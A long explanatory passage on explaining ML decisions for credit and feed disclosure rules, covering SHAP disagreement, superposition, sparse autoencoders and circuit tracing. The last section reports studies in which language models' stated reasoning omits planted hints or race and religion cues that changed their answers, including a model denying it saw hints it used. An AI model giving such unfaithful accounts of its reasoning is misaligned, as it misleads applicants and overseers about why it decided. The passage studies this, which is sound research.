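The models in these pairs agreed on labels but not necessarily on scores. If one model puts an applicant's risk of default at 51% and another at 99%, both may label her a likely defaulter. Two models that gave the same score for every possible input would be the same function, and their Shapley values would be identical if calculated with the same reference point. The 35.4% figure therefore describes different functions that gave the same label in the cases compared. All five models agreed on only 68.3% of test cases on average, so switching models would also have changed the outcome for many people.

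The models also differed slightly in accuracy. Logistic regression averaged 79.2%, while the tree models averaged 81.8% to 82.7%, a difference a lender might well care about.

Disagreement was concentrated between families of models. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models but 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. A further experiment included small neural networks:

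| Pair | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |

A lender can avoid much of the problem by using only tree models, but apparently not by using only neural networks. Thackshanaramana attributed the disagreement between networks to randomness in training and acknowledged that the paper's theory doesn't cover it.

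Under that theory, if the true pattern contains an interaction, the gap between tree and linear models persists however much data there is, because only tree models can learn the interaction. With enough data, though, the tree model would normally also become more accurate than the linear one, so the two would no longer be equally accurate. The attribution method also matters. When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison with LIME on five datasets, the difference in average correlation shrank from 0.261 to 0.078.

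In one controlled test, two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. (A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices.) Thackshanaramana took this as evidence that randomness in training explained none of the gap. But XGBoost's default settings don't use random sampling, so the two models were probably identical.

### Retraining the same kind of model

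*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (Lin and Wang, 2025) provides a better test of random seeds. Lin and Wang trained 100 XGBoost models to predict which customers would default the next month, using data on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts. The models had the same settings and different seeds. They performed almost equally well but were not identical. Lin and Wang then ranked all 79 inputs in each model by their total SHAP scores across customers.

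| Input | Rank across the 100 models |
|---|---|
| Credit limit | 1st in 96, 2nd in 4 |
| Two-month payment delay in the latest month | 2nd in 93, otherwise 1st or 3rd |
| Latest bill | 3rd in 56, 4th in 39, 5th in 5 |
| Latest payment | Between 3rd and 7th |
| Use of revolving credit a month earlier | 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st |
| Eight-month payment delay in the earliest month | 79th in all 100 |

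The same two inputs held the top two places in at least 97 of the 100 models. Inputs at the bottom also kept their places, while those in the middle moved a lot. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.9775. It was that high partly because rare categories were always near the bottom. For example, only two customers in the dataset had the eight-month delay.

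These results are encouraging for describing a credit model in general, but they are weaker evidence about individual refusals. A factor that ranks thirtieth across all customers can be the main problem for one unusual applicant, and Lin and Wang didn't measure how stable the reasons for refusing her would be. They did warn lenders against relying on a highly ranked but unstable factor in refusal notices.

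Neural networks have more sources of randomness. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They compared the top features of similarly accurate networks that gave the same answer for the same input. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally changed the explanations most. On images, the effects of the three sources differed much less.

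None of their datasets concerned credit, and they cautioned that different attributions don't prove that two networks work by different causal mechanisms. But even a model's top factor can rank much lower in another model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared the ten best models for each of 81 datasets and found a feature that ranked first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another with nearly identical accuracy.

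### Is the reason true, and will it last?

These results raise the legal questions of whether the reasons given to a refused applicant are true of the model used to refuse her, and whether they would still be true after the model's next update.

Regulation B covers the first question, since it requires the stated reasons to be factors "actually considered or scored". If two loan officers would both have refused an applicant, one because of her card use and the other because of her cash advances, the officer who handled her file tells the truth by giving his own reason. Likewise, a lender that uses the full-card rule can truthfully cite card use, even though the cash-advance rule is equally accurate.

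A notice can give false reasons if the lender explains the wrong version of its model. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant on Monday, retrains its network overnight, and uses the new version on Tuesday to work out the reasons for the refusal. If the new network also refuses her, nobody notices the mistake, but the reasons may differ from those behind Monday's decision. The lender can avoid this by keeping a copy of every version it uses.

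The lender would also be wrong to present the reason as a discovery about why people default. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that when many models are equally good, an analyst cannot determine which one generated the data. The lender knows that its model relied on card use, but it does not know whether card use causes defaults.

The second question matters to an applicant who wants to reapply. She might pay down her card and be refused again because the lender has switched to the cash-advance rule. Both notices would be true. Barocas and colleagues noted that lenders routinely retrain credit models to follow changes in the economy and in borrowers' behaviour. They discussed a proposal that lenders should approve anyone who has made the recommended changes, even if the model has changed since. This would protect applicants better than a more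 precise notice could.

A standing description has to remain true of the model currently in use, and EU platforms have to revise it when the main parameters change. Other good models can exist without making the description outdated, but switching to one makes it outdated if a factor enters or leaves the list or its importance no longer matches the text. In Lin and Wang's experiment, a statement that credit limit and recent late payment mattered most would have stayed true after nearly every retraining, while a ranking of twenty factors would probably have stayed true after very few.

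Real updates use new data as well as new seeds, so descriptions may go out of date faster than this experiment suggests. A company could probably slow the changes by starting each round of training from the previous network's weights, because new starting weights mattered so much in Apicella and colleagues' tests.

Multiplicity also lets a company choose its reasons by choosing its model. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) describe x-hacking, which means picking a model for its explanation instead of its performance. They tested two programs that automatically train and select models, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. For most datasets, nearly all of AutoGluon's best models had at least one top factor in common. H2O's often did not, which gave its users more freedom to choose. A rule that only requires true reasons doesn't prevent x-hacking, because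 the reasons are true of the model the company picked and uses.

### Reporting only what good models agree on

One response is to report only what all sufficiently accurate models have in common. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) sets a limit on acceptable error and keeps only the statements about features that hold for every model within that limit. This gives a partial order, in which some features rank above others and some pairs have no ranking.

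Laberge and colleagues illustrated the idea with five small neural networks and two correlated inputs that played identical roles in the true formula. Four of the networks ranked the second input above the first, but the fifth, which was the second most accurate, ranked the first above the second. Averaging the scores would rank the second input highest, even though the two inputs matter equally in the formula. Their method reports only that both matter more than a third input.

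Laberge and colleagues also applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. COMPAS had given a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences a higher score than a 54-year-old white man with three. The researchers trained their own models to imitate the scores and considered all those with a loss within 2% of the lowest. In every one, age was the most important factor and raised the younger man's score. Race raised his score in some models and lowered it in others, so the method yields no conclusion about race.

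This caution is reasonable for a researcher who can't see the actual model, but a company describing its own model needs to say more. If the deployed model counted race against the younger man, the company could not leave that out just because other good models didn't count it. A consensus statement is true of the deployed model if that model is in the set, but it may omit one of the model's main reasons. It is therefore more useful for showing which parts of a standing description are likely to remain true after retraining. Even then, the exact method works only for certain simpler models and random forests. With deep networks, a company would have to train a sample of models and could miss good ones that disagree.

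Later researchers have also tried to report the disagreement. In *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025), Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek plotted how a feature affects the output, averaged over good models, with a band showing how much the models vary. Thackshanaramana proposed scoring each case by the average rank correlation between the models' explanations. When four models had an average above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. A lender could use such a score to flag refusals whose reasons might change when the model is updated.

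An explanation averaged over several models can mislead readers who take it for the reasoning of an actual model. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, reconstructed a published method for finding genes associated with disease and refitted the model on 20 resamples of the patients. The averaged explanation listed 50 genes. The closest single model had only 23 of these in its own top 50, and no gene on the list was in the top 50 of all 20 models. Similarly, a lender that averaged the reasons from 20 networks but used only one to make decisions could send an applicant a list of reasons that none of the networks produced.

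The lender could instead decide using the average of all 20 networks. For methods such as SHAP, averaging the networks' scores then gives exactly the combined model's score, so the averaged reasons describe the system that decided. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), warned that combining models may only replace ambiguity about which model to use with ambiguity about which combination to use, since many combinations can fit equally well. That is a serious problem for a scientist trying to learn what causes defaults, but a lender only has to explain the combination it used.

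## What does superposition mean for naming factors inside a network?

Most of the reasons compared so far were input features, such as card use. A feed network may take in the pixels of a video and thousands of past clicks, and the user in Lyon could learn nothing from a list of pixels. Any factors he would recognise, such as a video's topic or tone, are internal features that someone first has to find.

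A factor inside a network would be easy to name if a single neuron responded to it and nothing else. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron responds to one visual property, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some neurons in real image models come close to this, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A platform that looked up its most active neuron for a cycling video might find that the same neuron also responds to legal notices and pictures of bridges.

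### Five topics in two numbers

Elhage and colleagues explained polysemantic neurons by superposition. A network can store more internal features than it has neurons if each feature gets its own direction across many neurons and the directions overlap. They demonstrated this in a model small enough to work through by hand. Its input x is a list of n features, most of them zero at any one time. The model compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstructs the list from them:

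h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b) = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one column for each feature. When feature j is active, it moves h in the direction of column Wⱼ. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives a reading for each feature, which measures how far h points along that feature's column. The bias b adds a constant to each reading. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the sum of Iⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² over many inputs, where Iⱼ is the importance of feature j.

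Storing another feature reduces this error, but it can also cause interference. If two columns aren't at right angles, activity in one feature changes the reading for the other. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains, for the same model, that m numbers allow only m directions at right angles, so any further features must overlap with others. Storing these extra features is never worth the interference without the "max" step. That step turns every reading below zero into exactly zero, so negative interference from a single active feature causes no error. A negative bias removes small positive readings too.

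Elhage and colleagues trained a model to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers. How many features it kept depended on how often they were active. When the features were usually active, the model kept the two most important, as directions at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon with 72 degrees between neighbours.

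Suppose that the five features are the topics of posts and that every column has length 1:

| Topic | Direction | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Cooking | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Cats | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Politics | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Travel | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The first number depends on all five topics. If it is 0.31, the post could be about cooking or travel, or slightly about football. Neither number identifies a topic on its own, even though the model stores five distinct topics.

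The reading for each topic is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the post's. A post about football alone gives 1 for football, 0.31 each for cooking and travel, and −0.81 each for cats and politics. The "max" step sets the negative readings to zero, and a bias of −0.31 does the same to the false positives for cooking and travel. The bias also lowers football's reading to 0.69, but lengthening every column by about 20% and setting the bias to −0.45 can restore it to 1.

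Now take a post about football and cats, whose directions are 144 degrees apart. They largely cancel out, and their sum is (0.19, 0.59). This has a length of 0.62 and points at exactly 72 degrees, the direction for cooking. These are the final readings with columns of length 1 and a bias of −0.31:

| Topic | Football only | Football and cooking | Football and cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0 |
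| Cooking | 0 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Cats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Politics | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Travel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Football and cooking are neighbours, so the model reconstructs that pair perfectly. For football and cats, it misses both topics and detects cooking, which is absent.

Superposition works only if such errors are rare, which requires that few features be active at once. If each topic independently appears in 10% of posts, about 8% of posts have two or more topics, and only half of the possible pairs are 144 degrees apart. If each topic appears in half of all posts, 81% have two or more.

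These errors also make it harder to name factors. Suppose a feed demoted every post with a positive reading for cooking. It would then demote a post about a footballer's cat, and the factor responsible would be called "cooking" even though the post has no cooking in it. An accurate name would be something like "cooking, or football together with cats", which a platform would be unlikely to list as a main parameter.

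The crowding is much milder in real networks because they have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also cautioned that it was very unclear which of their results would generalise to real networks.

### Recovering the features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the overlapping directions. Researchers run the original network on many inputs and record its activity, a, at some layer. The autoencoder turns each recording into a longer list, z, and back again:

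z = max(0, Ea + c)

â = Dz + d

E and D are tables of weights, and c and d are constants. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard version, training minimises

|a − â|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalises activity in z, so that only a few entries are active for any input. A larger λ leaves fewer active. Each column of D is a direction in the original network and a candidate internal feature. To name it, people or a language model look at the inputs that activate it most and describe what those inputs have in common.

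In the example with five topics, an ideal autoencoder would find the five directions of the pentagon and so separate topics that the two numbers mix. It still couldn't identify the post about football and cats, because the model compresses that post to the same two numbers as a post that is 62% about cooking.

The resulting lists of features, called dictionaries, are very large. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 entries for a single layer of Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used a method closely related to the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million entries across all layers of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. At fifty names a page, that dictionary would fill 600,000 pages. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that the most advanced models may need tens or hundreds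 of millions of entries.

### Does a network have one correct list?

A dictionary would be a much better basis for disclosure if every competent researcher found the same one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether autoencoders learn the same features when trained on the same model and data with different random starting weights. They paired each feature with its best match in the other dictionary and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity between the two was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions.

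Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, shared only 30% of their features. Two dictionaries for a much smaller model shared 42%, and about 35% of features appeared in only one of nine dictionaries. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. Dictionaries from autoencoders with the penalty described above overlapped more than those from a newer type that keeps a fixed number of entries active.

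Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, which was easy to recognise from its description. Its nearest match in the other dictionary was for word fragments, often in foreign languages. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features the model truly uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly states in its subtitle that good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

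The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *splitting*, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, "sport" might become "football transfers", "cycling" and "match injuries". In *absorption*, a narrow feature takes over some of the cases of a general one. A feature for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because another feature covers that word. If the same happened to a "violence" feature in a feed network, an auditor who switched it off would underestimate how much violence affects the ranking.

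If two features always occur together in the recorded activity, an autoencoder that learns only by reconstruction cannot reliably tell them apart without further assumptions, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Sometimes the network itself has merged the features. When Elhage and colleagues' model had too little room for two correlated features, it stored their combination instead, so "football or beer" might be the correct name.

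Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activity with known features. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four leading types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all very common ones, and the best recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a network's activity fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong. The loss of rare features is especially worrying for disclosure, because the decision about an unusual post or applicant may depend on them.

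They also tested whether features that are easy to name must be real. They compared ordinary autoencoders for language models with versions that had to keep some of their weights at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on an automated measure of how interpretable their features were, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and did about as well at making targeted changes to a model's answers. So a platform couldn't show that its network uses a factor just by finding a direction with a sensible name. This doesn't show that the features ordinary autoencoders find are meaningless, because the restricted versions still learned something.

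### Tracing one answer

A dictionary lists the features a network represents, some of which may have no effect on a given output. To find the ones that do, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built *attribution graphs* in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replaced parts of a language model with dictionary features and calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered the others and the output. The graphs also include "error nodes" for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce, and nobody can interpret those.

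Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model produced "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model's output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas features affected its output.

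"Dallas, Texas, capital, Austin" is close to the short explanation that disclosure rules seem to call for, but the researchers produced it by grouping many features by hand. About a hundred features are active at each *token*, which is a word or part of a word, so a ten-token question activates roughly a thousand. Ameisen and colleagues found that removing the least influential nine-tenths of the nodes typically cut the explained behaviour by only 20%. Hundreds of nodes remained, with tens of thousands of links between them. The short explanation also leaves out a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

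Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They wrote that even then it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that a faithful description would apparently need "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on, so it can't explain that choice. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the work.

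In another Anthropic example, researchers had trained a model to recommend chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. When they asked it for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Features for the trained bias contributed only weakly to this answer, less than features for herbs and other ordinary cooking. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". A list of the largest contributions would have ranked the bias low or left it out, just as the two-reason credit notice left out high utilisation.

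### Networks built to be read

Companies could also train networks that are easier to describe. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a feature over many other neurons, so there is less superposition.

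For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the network that could do it, known as a *circuit*. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One model needed just 12 nodes and 9 connections to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double ones, and a later part of the network copied that information to the end of the text. The models could still do the tasks when the researchers froze everything outside such circuits at its average value, but performance collapsed when they disabled the circuits themselves.

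They used their explanation of another circuit to predict a mistake nobody had yet seen. The model set the number of closing brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal and cause an error. The model made that error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Few explanations of credit refusals or feed rankings have passed a test like this.

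But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and the researchers took about a day to interpret each circuit they studied by hand. On harder tasks, some neurons still had several roles. Gao and colleagues left open the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be interpreted one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary networks.

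### Shoppers, film viewers and tables of data

Language models are some way from the systems that disclosure rules mostly cover. The best evidence on recommender systems is more encouraging. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, studied the lists of numbers that companies such as Amazon, where they work, use to represent each customer. They argued that each list is roughly a weighted sum,

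u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

where each d is the direction for a type of behaviour, such as buying things for a dog, and most of the w's are zero for any one person.

They tested this on 100,000 invented shoppers, each a mixture of two to six out of 75 types. They trained a recommender network on the shoppers' purchases, then used a sparse autoencoder to recover 73 of the 75 types. The autoencoder was less accurate at measuring how much each type counted for a given shopper. Its estimated mixtures had an average cosine of 0.58 with the true ones, compared with 0.78 for the best possible linear method. A company might therefore find the right factors but get their relative importance wrong, and EU rules on main parameters require it to explain both.

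Kozaczuk and colleagues also compared their autoencoder with one of Korznikov and colleagues' partly random versions. The partly random version performed comparably only when the dictionary was very large relative to the number of dimensions. This suggests that the criticism applies less to recommenders, whose dictionaries can be much smaller.

In a set of real American purchase records, about 23 of 512 features were active for each shopper, although the shoppers' representations came from a simpler method than a deep network. Film viewers' representations did come from deep networks, and about 80 of 1,024 features were active for each viewer. These active features reproduced about 96% of the variation between viewers. A language model named the features, with mixed results. The five that best described fans of *Jurassic Park* included "1990s B-grade sci-fi action" and "Low-quality 1990s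 action blockbuster". A viewer would understand these names but might dislike them. Some features tracked how much people watched rather than what they liked, and the researchers had to relabel them.

These features describe the customer, but a company would also have to show that they affect what the customer sees. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) provides some evidence that they do. Changing the features altered the recommendations in ways that consistently matched the features' names.

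The work closest to credit scoring uses tabular data. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert built a sparse autoencoder into the network, so that each prediction is a weighted sum of named internal features. In *XNNTab* (2025), they reported that this design predicted better than standard interpretable models and about as well as ordinary neural networks.

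With a network of this kind, a lender could give some interactions a single name. An earlier applicant's short history and high utilisation raised risk only in combination. If the network had one internal feature for that combination, the lender could list the pair as one reason instead of dividing their joint effect. The lender would still have to check that the feature responds only to that combination. Another training run might also produce different internal features, as happened with Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries.

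### A fixed list and a list for one output

Superposition prevents people from reading factors off single neurons. It also makes a fixed list of factors for all outputs hard to write, because a network can store millions of features and use different ones each time. But superposition works only because few features are active at once, so a short list of the features behind one output may still be possible.

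Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much these lists change from one output to the next. They gave five language models 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, such as addition and science questions, and for each example listed the 10% of neurons that seemed to matter most. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons on a list belonged to a common core, meaning neurons that were listed for at least half of that task's examples.

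Each task's core was small, but disabling it reduced accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than disabling other tasks' cores did. A fixed description could therefore name a few things that matter for a task while leaving out most of what mattered in each case.

Larger parts of the network gave much more stable lists, with typical shares of 78–89%. But the lists were largely the same for unrelated tasks, so they explained little about any of them. Similarly, a lender would explain little about any refusal if it told every refused applicant that the principal reason was its scoring software. In the one model where Li and Subramani tried features from sparse autoencoders, the features were only slightly more consistent than neurons.

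Even for one output, "few" can mean few compared with millions. In Li and Subramani's experiment, 10% of the neurons was at least 22,900. These are other counts for a single output or person:

| System | Count |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's dictionaries | About 100 active features per token |
| Attribution graph for a short prompt, after simplification | Hundreds of nodes |
| Earlier circuits of autoencoder features, according to Gao and colleagues | Thousands of nodes |
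| Film viewers' representations | About 80 active features |
| Shoppers' representations | About 23 active features |
| Weight-sparse model closing a quotation | 12 nodes |

The counts aren't directly comparable, because an active feature may not affect the output and a node may be a feature, a neuron or part of one. But only the last count is close to the four reasons a refusal notice usually gives. It comes from a very simple task in a model built to be easy to interpret.

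Some researchers are more optimistic about ordinary models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that only a small share of neurons is involved in a given behaviour. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found that a small subset of autoencoder features governed a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical. A disclosure could also leave out minor features or group similar ones, as Lindsey and colleagues did for Dallas and as the European Commission's guidelines allow for main parameters. But each heading would then cover many separate effects, as in the case of the lender with 400 questions.

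Many internal features have plain names, but the names often fit badly. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas example mainly responds to Texan law and government, which had little to do with the question. The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a worse mismatch. How strongly a feature activates can also carry information, so reporting only that a "cooking" feature is active might leave out information even where "cooking" is the right word.

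Superposition is less of a problem for explaining a credit refusal than for explaining a feed. A lender explains one decision at a time and can cite input features, which have names however the network stores information internally. A feed relies much more on internal features, and the ones that matter are likely to vary more from one output to the next. Yet the Digital Services Act requires a general list of factors for feeds.

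## Can a language model state the factors behind its own decision?

Finding a network's internal features takes researchers, computing power and access to the model. A company that makes decisions with a language model can much more easily ask the model for its reasons. A lender could paste in an application, tell the model to approve or refuse it, and request the principal reasons in the same message. The reasons the model gives are a self-explanation, a language model's own statement of why it gave an answer.

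A language model's explanations of its own decisions take the form that disclosure rules call for, since they are short and use ordinary names for things. It is doubtful whether the factors they name actually affected the decision. The model produces its reasons as it produces all its text, by generating likely words, and it learned what is likely from a vast number of human explanations. "Your balance is high relative to your limit" is a likely reason for refusing anyone with a high balance, whether or not the balance affected this refusal. Pratama and Tseng warned that fluency makes an ungrounded credit rationale more persuasive than the correct one.

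Some lenders may instead want a language model to explain a decision that a separate credit model made. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) found that language models generally ranked a credit model's factors poorly unless the researchers supplied the ranking. That is unsurprising, since a language model has no access to the inside of another model. It might have some access to its own internal workings when it explains its own decision.

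### Planting a hint

Researchers test a self-explanation by changing one part of the input, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the explanation mentions that part. Suppose a loan application includes a broker's note that says "solid applicant", and the model approves the loan, citing a steady income. If the model rejects the same application without the note, the note affected the decision and the explanation left it out.

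Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman introduced this kind of test for modern language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing details to prompts, such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their explanations didn't mention it.

Those models wrote a *chain of thought*, a passage of step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to write much longer ones, which might show more of what led to an answer. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with multiple-choice questions and six types of planted hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the results. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1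 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the acknowledgment rates a little, then stopped helping. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models writing that they saw no hints in a question while using one to answer it.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models that anyone can download, some of them released in early 2026. Each model first answered 498 questions without a hint, then answered them again with each of the six hints. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the answer it suggested, and then calculated

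acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models, and larger models did not do consistently better. The type of hint mattered a great deal, and so did the method of deciding what counts as an acknowledgement:

| What the hint told the model | Rate with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Rate with keyword search, then three other models as judges |
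|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this as the correct answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

(The sixth hint moved the suggested answer to first place and rarely changed anything.) For the professor hint, the keyword search accepted any passage that mentioned what an expert had said, while Claude Sonnet 4 checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that mentions the professor and then appears to work out the same answer independently passes the first test and may fail the second. A credit refusal notice would have to pass the second test, because merely mentioning an applicant's address doesn't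 disclose it as a reason.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the tests. A lender therefore could not look up an acknowledgement rate as a fixed property of a model.

Applicants would also normally see only the final answer, not the chain of thought. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of influenced chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The gap may exaggerate the problem, because the prompt told the models to select an answer but didn't ask them to justify it. Still, a lender that kept only the final answers would discard the more informative text.

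*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, also doubts that self-explanations are faithful, but argues that existing tests, including hint tests, can't settle the matter. One reason is that a language model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input. With three wrong options, a random switch lands on the hinted one about a third of the time, and the test then wrongly counts the hint as influential. Young used settings that keep randomness low, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

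*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An incomplete account may well be accurate in what it includes. That defence is weaker for a credit refusal notice, because Regulation B doesn't let a lender leave out a principal reason.

### Decisions about jobs and loans

Résumés and loan applications contain many details that could have the same effect on a model as planted exam hints. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés, changed only the details that signalled race or sex, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction against bias.

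In simple prompts, these instructions nearly eliminated the gaps. The gaps returned when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing names wouldn't necessarily help an employer, because the models also responded to membership of a historically Black college's alumni network.

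Karvonen and Marks searched the stated reasons for keywords and had another model review them, and found no mention of race or sex. They also found none in Claude 4 Sonnet's chains of thought for the 63 résumés on which its decision flipped when the demographic signal changed.

The evidence is stronger for the whole set of résumés than for any one candidate. A few of the 63 decisions might have flipped anyway on a second run. But random flips should go in both directions about equally often, so they can't explain a steady gap of 10 or 11 points. To learn about one candidate, an employer would have to run each version of her résumé many times.

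Karvonen and Marks knew which factors they were looking for, whereas *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search. One language model read some applications and proposed factors that might matter. For each factor, it then wrote two versions of each application, one with more of the factor and one with less, and the model under test decided both. The researchers reported a factor as unstated if it shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain and the tested model cited it as a justification in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision differed between the two versions.

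They applied this to seven models and three tasks, and every model had unstated factors in at least one task. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion instead of a majority one, which is about 90 extra approvals over 2,500 applications. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the debt-to-income ratio insurmountable when it refused one, and said good credit outweighed the ratio when it approved the other.

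A lender that copied the first of those explanations into a refusal notice would cite a real number from the file, and the applicant would have no reason to doubt it. Shanklin and colleagues pointed out that a notice can deter discrimination only if it gives the real grounds. Otherwise, a lender can disclose an innocuous reason for a decision that was actually based on a protected characteristic. A lender that copied the model's explanation wouldn't know it was doing this.

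Some unstated factors were less obvious than race or religion. Two of Google's Gemma models approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than others. The researchers called any systematic shift a "bias", without judging whether it was unfair. They also cautioned that rewriting an application to change one factor could change other things too, though a check had removed 42% of the proposed factors, mostly to avoid this problem.

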